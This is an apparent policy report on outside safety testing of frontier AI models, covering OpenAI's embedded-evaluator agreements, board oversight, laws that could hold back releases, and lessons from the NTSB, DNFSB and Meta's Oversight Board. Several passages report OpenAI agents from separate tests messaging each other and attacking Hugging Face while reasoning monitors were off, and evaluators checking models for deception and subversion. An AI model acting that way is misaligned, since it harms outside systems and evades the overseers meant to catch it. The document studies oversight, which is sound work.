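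### How far this is from employee-like access

Many critics compared the agreements with what Altman had said in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's Slack, its internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio reported that she compared this to being an employee who has no Slack and may discuss the company's business only with approved colleagues.

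Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. It cited a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Ideally, METR had wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other safety employees, and all three said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." He knows the subject well, but he may not be neutral because OpenAI had just fired him.

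OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

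OpenAI is right that the field has no settled standard, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there is none for access, reporting or funding. But by November OpenAI had the Forum's five conditions and Anthropic's terms with METR to work from. The lack of a standard may explain why the four agreements differ, but not why they provide less than Altman had promised.

The narrower access may be enough for some questions. If Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded deception, the training records probably matter more than office conversation. Limits on contact with staff do more harm when the evaluator doesn't yet know what to ask.

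The events before the Hugging Face attack illustrate this. In May, one team at OpenAI noticed that agents from separate tests were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on those evaluations. An evaluator limited to an agreed list of claims, models and colleagues could easily have missed all of this, while one who could read the staff's messages might have asked why the agents were talking to each other.

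The rule about unapproved employees may be the most damaging restriction. If one of them approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Outside evaluators most need to hear from employees who think a manager has hidden a problem, and those employees will probably mind OpenAI's involvement, even if someone with an innocent technical point might not.

Altman's promise was meant to bind OpenAI, but "employee-like" is vague enough for OpenAI to claim that it is on the way to keeping the promise. OpenAI's announcement cited its commitments under the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention the pledge of 12 September. So far OpenAI has faced bad press and criticism from researchers over the difference between the pledge and the programme. Mowshowitz was glad that the programme existed at all, since he thought nobody was forcing OpenAI to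 run it. ITPro saw more political pressure behind it, and reported that California had sued OpenAI over what the state called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If ITPro is right, a company that cared little about safety might well have announced the same programme.

### Taking a finding to the board

The Forum wants evaluators to be able to reach a company's directors without going through its executives. At OpenAI, the directors on the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the company's nonprofit parent, can reportedly require safeguards and even halt a model's release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a role for the committee when the company restructured in October 2025. On safety and security, directors are supposed to consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not the interests of shareholders.

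The committee has used this authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had held models back in many other cases. He said there had been no pushback. Nobody has published which models these were or what worried the committee.

These delays, like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, are better evidence of care than inviting evaluators is, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have sought credit for them. But the evidence for them comes from the committee's own chair, and without knowing the reasons for the delays, it's hard to say how serious the problems were or how much OpenAI gave up.

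This committee could stop a release if Apollo brought it strong signs of subversion. But in the accounts of the November agreements by Boise State Public Radio, ITPro and Mother Jones, no assessor has a right to take findings to the committee. Apollo could publish its finding and hope that the directors read it, but its reports may come out after a model has launched. A private warning during training would be much more useful to the committee.

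The committee might also struggle to judge a technical warning. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. They would need that help with a result as hard to interpret as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Embedded evaluators could provide some of it if OpenAI let them brief the committee.

In September, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. The other directors have to set aside the company's commercial interests when they consider safety, then take them into account again for other business. The restructuring agreements require a second director who sits only on the nonprofit board, within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI had not named one when the group published its report.

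It is also unclear how far the committee's power extends beyond releases, because OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" decision. This matters because the new assessments focus on training and internal use, where the summer's attack began. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract language, which would show whether the committee could stop a dangerous training run in response to an evaluator's warning, or could act only once OpenAI wanted to release the resulting model.

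## Laws and promises that would hold a release back

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on his blog AI Lab Watch, suggested that an outside test could bind a developer if the company agreed not to deploy a model until a particular evaluation found it safe. "This seems unlikely to happen (for actually meaningful evals) except by regulation," he wrote.

At the time, he knew of only one recent case in which a developer had given an outside evaluator access before release. Such access is now common, and most of it is voluntary. But none of the arrangements made public so far makes a model's launch depend on an outsider's result, and the laws passed since 2024 mostly don't either. They tend to require developers to have their models tested, or only to disclose whether testing took place, but don't require the models to pass.

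### Three designs

An obligation to delay a release must specify what starts and ends the delay and who judges the model. The proposals so far do this in three ways.

| | Minimum testing period | Hold until findings are answered | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The tester receives the model | The tester reports an adverse finding | Someone with authority objects, or has not yet approved |
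| Who decides | Nobody, since the length is fixed | The developer, if any answer will do; otherwise whoever must accept the answer | The tester, a public authority or a court |
| What ends it | The period runs out | The developer replies or makes the repair | The objector is satisfied or overruled |
| Who has proposed it | President Trump's order of June 2026, as a voluntary request for 30 days | Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, for the National Security Agency's recommendations | Stein-Perlman raised the tester's version; New York's legislature passed one that relied on the courts |

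A minimum period before release is the easiest option to administer. But it treats good and bad models alike, and once it ends, the developer can launch the model regardless of what the tester found.

The effect of a hold depends on what counts as an answer. When METR asked for clear criteria for High capability in gpt-oss, OpenAI replied that it had clarified them, and METR disagreed. OpenAI's one sentence would have ended a hold that required only a written reply, but if METR had needed to accept the reply, the release would have waited until OpenAI produced its thresholds or somebody settled the dispute. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill is stricter because developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations. If the agency could recommend against releasing a model, it would have something close to a veto.

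A tester's veto would be weakened by the fact that developers usually choose their testers, so a company could avoid a strict one next time. The British institute doesn't want a veto while the science is so young, and Stein-Perlman himself doubted that any evaluation existing in 2024 was good enough to force on companies, though he thought evaluators could build better ones if governments were interested. Two years later, METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol still differed too widely to be a good basis for a veto.

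A public authority is harder for a developer to replace, and people can challenge its decisions in court. But it may also act on thin evidence. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 worked as a veto after the fact, with no test or threshold that Anthropic could have checked in advance.

### What thirty days would change

Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra would not have been enough for even the lightest of the British institute's three tiers of testing. Thirty days would be enough for the first two tiers, but would leave between two days and just over two weeks for the third, which can take several weeks. The 90 days that Trump's order reportedly contained before lobbying would probably be enough for all three.

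The period's starting point matters about as much as its length. METR tested an early version of GPT-4, and Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, rather than the versions that went on sale. If the period began when a tester received any version, a developer could hand over an early one and spend the 30 days finishing the model. The period should therefore start when the tester gets the version that the developer plans to sell, along with the helpful-only copy.

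If every change restarted the period, a developer that learned of a fault on day 25 would lose almost a month by fixing it, and might instead argue that the fault was harmless. But if no change restarted it, nobody outside the developer would check the repair, as happened with Opus 4. A shorter second period, only for retesting the repaired behaviour, would mostly avoid both problems.

No minimum testing period would catch everything. Eighty-nine days after Astra went on sale, the British institute reported that the model could break into its simulated company network. Extra time is also useful only if the tester has staff to use it, which is doubtful for the American testing centre. An overstretched agency might let the 30 days pass with little done. If a rule instead required the agency to finish before release, the same shortage would block launches, including those of harmless models.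 A deadline for the tester would at least keep launches from being held up indefinitely.

Delay can also do harm, because people who defend computer networks or do medical research would wait another month for a better model that may help them. Early access for vetted users could reduce that harm, but they would be using the model before the tests were complete.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union has the most detailed rules in force. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on a very large scale. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply, but following the Code is not conclusive proof.

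The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the Commission's AI Office, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final text requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Evaluators should get adequate access, including to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

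The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions that let a developer skip outside evaluation. The first applies if the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe. This is sensible for a minor update, and the developer must justify the comparison to the AI Office. The second applies if the developer makes reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and fails. If they are all busy, the developer can release the model without outside evaluation instead of having to wait.

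If an evaluator finds a problem, the Code appears to require the company to hold the model back. Signatories will proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If they are not, the company must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risks again before going ahead. The rule covers development and internal use as well as sales, so in principle it could have applied to the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

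But the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote. If an outside evaluator considers a risk unacceptable and the company disagrees, the launch decision under the Code depends on the company's view.

The company does have to write those criteria down. For most risks, they must include a margin for error and measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. The company must confirm its framework, which contains the criteria, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so, so the office should have it about a week before launch. That would have helped with gpt-oss, whose thresholds OpenAI kept private.

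The Code also requires developers to respond to outside evaluators, though only weakly. Before launch, the developer must send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision to proceed and describes "whether and how input from independent external evaluators" informed it. The developer must attach any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, so officials can compare the two accounts. In such a report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have had to explain what part the British finding played in the release, provided that it counted the institute among its outside evaluators. Its public system card did not explain this. The duty is lighter than having to answer each finding, since a company could write that it considered the evaluators' input and reached a different view.

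When evaluators test a model already on the market, the company can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless disclosure would materially increase the risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason. It also can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These terms are considerably better for evaluators than the contracts OpenAI described in 2025, which required its written approval before they could publish anything.

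The Commission's powers under the AI Act back up the Code, and it has been able to use them against these developers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, and it can ask a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the closest thing to a public veto in the laws covered here. However, a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it launches a model, and an outside tester's adverse finding gives officials a reason to look into the model but doesn't trigger the powers automatically.

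### New York's short-lived ban

New York briefly adopted a standard that a model had to meet before deployment. In June 2025, the state legislature approved the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), which forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting criminally without meaningful human involvement.

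Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), became law on 27 March 2026 and applies from January 2027.

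| | As first passed | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developer "shall not deploy" them | No such ban |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Not required, but the developer must state how far outsiders were involved |
| Use inside the company | Counts as deployment, except for development and testing | Does not count as deployment, but the developer must send the state summaries of its risk assessments |
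| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court order to stop | Available to the attorney general | Not among the listed remedies |

Under the first version, the attorney general could have used an adverse finding as evidence when asking a judge to stop the release. This would have been difficult because the state would have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable, often before anything had gone wrong. But the law also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and the state's experts could have used those records.

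Under the amended version, a developer that receives an adverse finding must summarise its own risk assessments and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved." It could write that an outside organisation tested the model for three days. It doesn't have to say what the organisation concluded unless the omission would make a statement about catastrophic risk materially false or misleading, which the law forbids.

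That prohibition may prove useful, because a company that advertised a model as safe despite having a serious outside finding to the contrary would take a legal risk. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and most disagreements about evaluations would probably fall within that exception.

The amended law forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York only if the developer has not filed a current disclosure statement or has not paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers details such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts.

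California's law, SB 53, supplied much of the amended text. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The two states' laws differ on details such as the deadline for incident reports, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

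New York gives some legal force to a developer's own rules. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company fails to follow it. If a company promised in its framework to delay a release whenever an outside tester reported a certain result, that promise would be enforceable. The penalty is small, however. The law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty would be less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. A company can also avoid penalties by writing a vaguer framework.

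### Illinois audits the company

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The bill, SB 315, had passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Anthropic's arrangement with its business partner Accenture might not meet that standard.

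The auditor gets unredacted documents and checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. The report must describe any material deviations and include any recommendations for improving compliance. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit examines the company's conduct over a year rather than a particular model before launch. If a developer released a model in February against its own rules, the public might learn of it from an audit the following winter. The company could then face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its framework, or up to $3 million if it had done so before. It could also face a penalty for failing to commission the audit. But the law doesn't require the company to answer the auditor's recommendations, and it sets no penalty for ignoring them.

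Employees get more of a response than the auditor does. The law requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for staff who assess or manage critical safety risks. Anyone who reports a danger through it must get monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, unless an employee has accused them of wrongdoing. The same wording could easily have covered outside testers, giving them the reply and the access to the board that the embedded evaluators at OpenAI lack.

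### A test without a pass mark

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill that would make testing compulsory. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met "required safety criteria". Developers would then have to pass the tests as well as take them, but the bill doesn't contain any such criteria.

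The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)." Subsection (a) requires developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over what the department requests, which may include the model's code, training data and weights. The department would test the model, give the company a formal report, and develop recommended containment and mitigation measures. A company that had taken part and supplied the material could launch the model even if the report was terrible.

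To make developers pass an outside test before release, a law must require the test and set a standard for passing it. The first New York law set a standard without requiring an outside test, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires a test but has no standard.

The bill could still delay a release, because it doesn't say when a developer has finished taking part. If enrolling and handing over documents were enough, a company could launch almost immediately. If it had to wait for the tests to end, the department could hold up the release for as long as the tests took, because the bill gives the department no deadline. The fine for launching too early is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, so launching 30 days too early would cost a developer at least $30 million.

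The senators seem to have meant the programme as a first step. Within 360 days of the bill's enactment, it would have to send Congress a plan recommending certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. This is fair while the science is immature, since officials would learn what the tests can measure before deciding what a model must score. Congress would still have to enact a second law to require models to pass the tests.

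According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, as of June 2026 the Senate had taken no action on the bill since sending it to committee on the day it was introduced. A broader draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn includes a testing programme under almost the same headings.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can promise to hold back a model even if no law requires it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and now would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

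Anthropic argued that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest safeguards may set the pace of development, and the careful developer may lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The argument is partly convincing, because a company that stopped for a year would probably lose customers, staff and influence, and its rivals might still release equally dangerous models on the same schedule.

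Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, and Mowshowitz concluded that nothing in the new policy is a commitment. The natural objection to withdrawing the old pledge is that it mattered only when keeping it was against Anthropic's interests. Competition was the most predictable reason to break it, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. If competition justifies withdrawing the pledge, outsiders always had less reason to rely on it.

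The new condition is also hard to check, because Anthropic would have to judge how far ahead it was without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. Even if it judged correctly, the policy is least likely to produce a pause in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to cut testing short.

In Anthropic's defence, announcing the change was better than keeping the pledge and ignoring it. The change also hasn't stopped Anthropic from delaying models, such as the Mythos class, and OpenAI has postponed or shelved several of its own. Companies do delay models when they think they should, but they are much less willing to let someone else decide or to bind themselves in advance.

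Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge is a fairly good argument for a legal delay. A rule that held every developer to the same testing period would delay them all without giving a less careful one the lead. Foreign developers could still carry on wherever the rule didn't apply, but it would deal with competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell to many of the same customers.

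The state laws do much less than this. They let a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If New York's amended law had applied in February, and the pledge had been part of the framework the law requires, Anthropic could still have withdrawn the pledge, but it would have had to justify the change publicly.

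## Duties to answer safety bodies in other fields

Some American government departments have for decades had a duty like the one in New York's law. They must explain their decisions but need not change them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends ways to prevent them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises on safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. Neither board can order anyone to follow its advice, but the law requires the department it advises to answer in writing. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accepted a similar duty to its Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders it set up to review its decisions about users' posts.

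| | NTSB | DNFSB | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Secretary of Transportation | Secretary of Energy | Meta |
| Basis of the duty | Federal law | Federal law | Rules that Meta accepted |
| Deadline | 90 days | 45 days after publication, plus up to 45 more if the board agrees | 60 days |
| Form of the answer | Adopt all, part or none, with a timetable for what it adopts and reasons for what it refuses | Accept or reject, in whole or part, with planned actions | Public reply to each policy recommendation |
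| After a refusal | The NTSB can object, but the law sets no deadline for a second answer | The board reaffirms or revises its advice, and the Secretary has 30 days to make a final decision with reasons | Meta need not reconsider |

### The NTSB's record

The duty to answer the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) dates from 1975. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to put each recommendation and reply in a free online database. The Secretary of Transportation also sends Congress a yearly report on airline safety recommendations that the department has refused or not yet carried out.

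The NTSB judges the replies itself and keeps each recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up, which usually takes several years. It has issued more than 15,600 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82 per cent of them as acceptable, according to its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*.

That percentage covers companies, states and other recipients as well as the Department of Transportation. For the department's agencies and the Coast Guard, the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 36 recommendations closed as acceptable that year and seven as unacceptable. An agency can have a good record on closed recommendations while still resisting many others. Another 197 were still open with a reply that the NTSB considered unacceptable, 60 of them at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

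A high acceptance rate also doesn't show that the duty caused it. The legal duty covers only the Secretary of Transportation. The NTSB asks everyone else to reply within 90 days too, but tells them in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* that it "can only make recommendations". Excluding the transport agencies and the Coast Guard, the NTSB closed 77 recommendations as acceptable and five as unacceptable in 2025. The acceptable share was 94 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the agencies and the Coast Guard.

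This probably reflects what the NTSB asks of each group. It often asks agencies for new regulations, whereas a manufacturer may only need to change a manual. For example, after a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, De Havilland Canada told mechanics to replace a small lock ring whenever they took apart one part of the tail controls, and the NTSB closed the recommendation. The percentages are rough, because the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower totals for 2025 than the annual report.

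### What a forced explanation looks like

A department can meet its deadline with a poor answer. Three of the recommendations that the NTSB closed as unacceptable in 2025 asked the FAA for a definition of "aerial work" in its regulations, guidance for inspectors, and a single set of national standards for commercial air tours. According to the NTSB's summaries, the FAA answered all three by defending how it interprets "aerial work". That addresses the request for a definition but barely addresses the request for national standards.

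The rest of the FAA's answers on the inspectors and the air tours was also nearly the same. In both, the FAA cited a new rule requiring more operators to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. The NTSB replied that such a system was no substitute for national standards. The FAA's original letters may have been more specific than these summaries.

British company law offers evidence from many more cases. Companies listed in London must follow a code on matters such as independent directors, or explain why they don't, a rule known as "comply or explain". *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave shareholders standard explanations with little information.

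The rise in compliance could mean that having to explain pushed companies towards better practice, or that they found it easier to comply on paper than to defend an unusual arrangement that suited them. Either way, the duty did not reliably produce good reasons. OpenAI's three published rejections of advice on gpt-oss were more specific than the British companies' explanations, but OpenAI volunteered them. A legal duty would also apply to developers that would rather say nothing, and their explanations would probably be more like those of the British companies.

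### A recommendation the FAA refused

One of the NTSB's longest-running disputes with the FAA is over a cockpit warning system. Aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcast their position, and those with ADS-B In receive the broadcasts, so their pilots can see nearby traffic. In February 2008, when the FAA was writing a rule to require only ADS-B Out, the NTSB urged it to require ADS-B In as well, according to The Air Current.

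In 2019 two air tour planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six people. The NTSB then recommended that the FAA require both systems on all commuter and on-demand flights. The FAA agreed that the systems "contribute to aviation safety" but preferred to encourage voluntary use because a new rule could "take several years."

The NTSB objected in 2022. The FAA took almost a year and a half to reply, which it could do because the 90-day limit applies only to the first answer. It said that its existing requirements "adequately address the needs of aviation safety" and that it would not add to them. It repeated this refusal in 2024.

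On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Neither aircraft had a full ADS-B In installation. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, told senators in her *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* that a full installation could have warned the helicopter's pilots, who got no warning, 48 seconds before the collision. The airliner's crew would have had 59 seconds of warning instead of 19.5.

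That is strong evidence that the FAA should have listened in 2008, although Homendy was defending her own agency's advice. It is weaker evidence against the later refusal, because the recommendation made after Ketchikan covered commuter and on-demand flights and would not have put the system in a scheduled airliner or an Army helicopter.

After the collision, the FAA changed its position. The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, and the NTSB published the FAA's answers on 18 May 2026, the last day of the 90-day window. The FAA wrote that it "will initiate rulemaking" on ADS-B In, but that legislation could affect the timing and approach. It wrote only that it was reviewing or evaluating many of the other recommendations.

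Congress had trouble agreeing on what to require. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would mandate ADS-B In. In February the House voted 264 to 133 for it, according to The Lobby News' *ROTOR Act*, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under the procedure it used. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support (Duquesne Law, *U.S. House Rejects ROTOR Act after Pentagon Withdraws Support*). In April the House passed a rival bill, the ALERT Act. The NTSB wrote that one version of that bill "fails to implement our recommendation". In late July, a year and a half after the collision, Homendy was still calling for action on all 50 recommendations.

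The duty to answer left a public record of the NTSB's warning, the FAA's reply and how long the FAA had taken. The record made it much easier to hold the FAA responsible after the collision, but for 17 years it wasn't enough to make the agency act.

The FAA has resisted other NTSB recommendations too. Homendy testified that after a 2009 crash near Buffalo killed 50 people, the NTSB sent the FAA 25 recommendations and later closed ten of them, rating the FAA's response unacceptable. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had either been closed with that rating or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

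### A second answer, with a deadline

The Secretary of Energy can't leave an objection unanswered for a year and a half. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), a dispute with the DNFSB goes through these steps:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It publishes the final recommendation and invites comments from the public.
3. The Secretary publicly accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part.
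4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board must reaffirm or revise its advice.
5. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasoning and send it to committees of Congress.

After accepting a recommendation, the Secretary must send the board a plan within 90 days and normally finish the work within a year after that, or explain the delay to Congress. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the President decides instead of the Secretary, who runs the sites.

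Congress made the DNFSB an adviser rather than a regulator as a compromise. A history on the DNFSB's own website calls its authority "effectively action-forcing", which is generous because the Department of Energy can still refuse its advice. In 2019 the department rejected advice on protecting workers from fires and explosions at the Savannah River Site's tritium facilities, as Leone (2019) reported in *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety*.

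By 2009 the board had issued 50 sets of advice containing 227 specific recommendations, according to the DNFSB's *Recommendations* page, which doesn't show how many the department accepted. The count shows that the board issues only two or three sets a year, while the NTSB made 131 recommendations in 2025 alone. A Secretary can reasonably go through two rounds of published argument over a few sets a year, but it would be hard to do the same for everything an AI tester suggests, since METR made 17 recommendations about gpt-oss alone.

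The board has recently struggled to do its work. It should have five members but had only one by January 2026, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says* (2026). The law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to the department's sites, staff and information, but in July the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the department had refused some of its requests and not responded to others. It called these the most significant access problems in its history.

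Congress and the public know about those refusals because the board must report twice a year on every written request that was denied. A similar rule for Apollo's requests to OpenAI would at least show readers how often OpenAI refused them.

### Binding and advisory decisions at Meta

Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It only has to reply publicly to the board's policy recommendations.

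In June 2023 the Oversight Board issued a binding decision and a non-binding recommendation in the same case. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta had left it up. The board overruled Meta, which then removed the video. The board also recommended suspending his Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months. Meta declined in August, explaining that a suspension would not be consistent with its policies.

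The difference in legal force probably mattered, but so did the stakes. Removing one video is a much smaller step than barring a head of government from posting for six months, and Meta might have resisted the ban even if the order had been binding.

Meta accepts much of the advice it could refuse. When the Oversight Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it made 19 recommendations. Meta promised to carry out 15 in full and one in part, was still considering two, and rejected one. These figures cover promises rather than completed changes, and Meta may already have been planning some of them.

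### What would carry over to AI developers

The two American laws bind government departments, which depend on Congress for their budgets and answer to its committees. The same law places no such duty on a private company that receives an NTSB recommendation. Meta is more like an AI developer, but its duty comes from rules it accepted, not from a statute. A legislature that wanted AI companies to answer outside testers would therefore have to extend the duty to private firms. Illinois has already created a similar duty toward AI companies' employees, who must get regular updates after reporting a danger.

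The FAA also can't replace the NTSB with a more lenient investigator, so the NTSB can rate the FAA's answers unacceptable without risking its access to the next crash. Most AI testers don't have that security, so a duty to answer would work better if it covered any qualified tester that had examined the model, or if a public body assigned the testers.

The NTSB's database would be the easiest part to copy. For each finding, a public list could show the developer's reply, whether the tester accepted it, and whether the matter was still open. The eight recommendations on gpt-oss that OpenAI declined without publishing its reasons would have appeared there as unexplained refusals. Some entries would have to stay private for a time, since describing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. The law on the DNFSB makes a similar exception for classified information.

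Deadlines for AI developers would need to be much shorter. Aircraft fly for decades, so an answer that takes 90 days can still prevent most of the harm. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra 56 days after it released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public. If a tester had reported a fault in Sol on the day it came out, OpenAI could have met a 90-day deadline and still answered after it had replaced the model.

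The NTSB asks for answers to urgent recommendations within 30 days, but even that could be too slow for a model close to launch. For findings made before release, it would make more sense to require the developer to answer before launching the model. This matters most for open-weight models like gpt-oss, which a developer can't repair after release.

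## What a delay, a response or a rebuttal adds to the signal

In most of the AI cases so far, a developer let outsiders examine its model or its safety evidence without promising to act on what they found.

| Case | Who tested or reviewed | Who controlled publication | Was an answer owed? | Could a finding hold the release? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | METR | OpenAI, through non-disclosure terms | No | No | OpenAI released a later version that METR never received |
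| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo | Anthropic reported the advice in its system card | No | No | Anthropic retrained the model and released it without a retest by Apollo |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | OpenAI announced the flaws | No | No, it was already on sale | OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang | OpenAI approved METR's text | No, OpenAI volunteered one | No | OpenAI adopted 11 of 22 recommendations and published reasons for refusing three |
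| Anthropic's risk reports, 2025–26 | METR | METR, though Anthropic could keep material confidential | No | No, the models were in use | Anthropic revised some of its reports |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Researchers at Amazon | Most of the public account is Anthropic's | No | Yes, by government order after launch | Anthropic withdrew the model for 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR | OpenAI approved the text | No | No | OpenAI released it, and METR had not advised against this |
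| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | UK AISI and Apollo | OpenAI summarised the tests, and UK AISI later published its own report | No | No | OpenAI released it |
| Embedded evaluators, late 2026 | METR at Anthropic, four organisations at OpenAI | Mostly the evaluators, with redactions | Only on some facts learned from OpenAI's staff | None reported | Most of the work is still under way |

No tester in the table could hold back a release, and no developer had to say what it would do about a finding. A government issued the only order that bound a developer.

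The cases differ most in who could publish. In 2023 METR had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and by October 2026 Anthropic had given up its veto over METR's assessments. OpenAI kept a right of approval for longer, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. But requiring approval doesn't always lead to large cuts. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had cut from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

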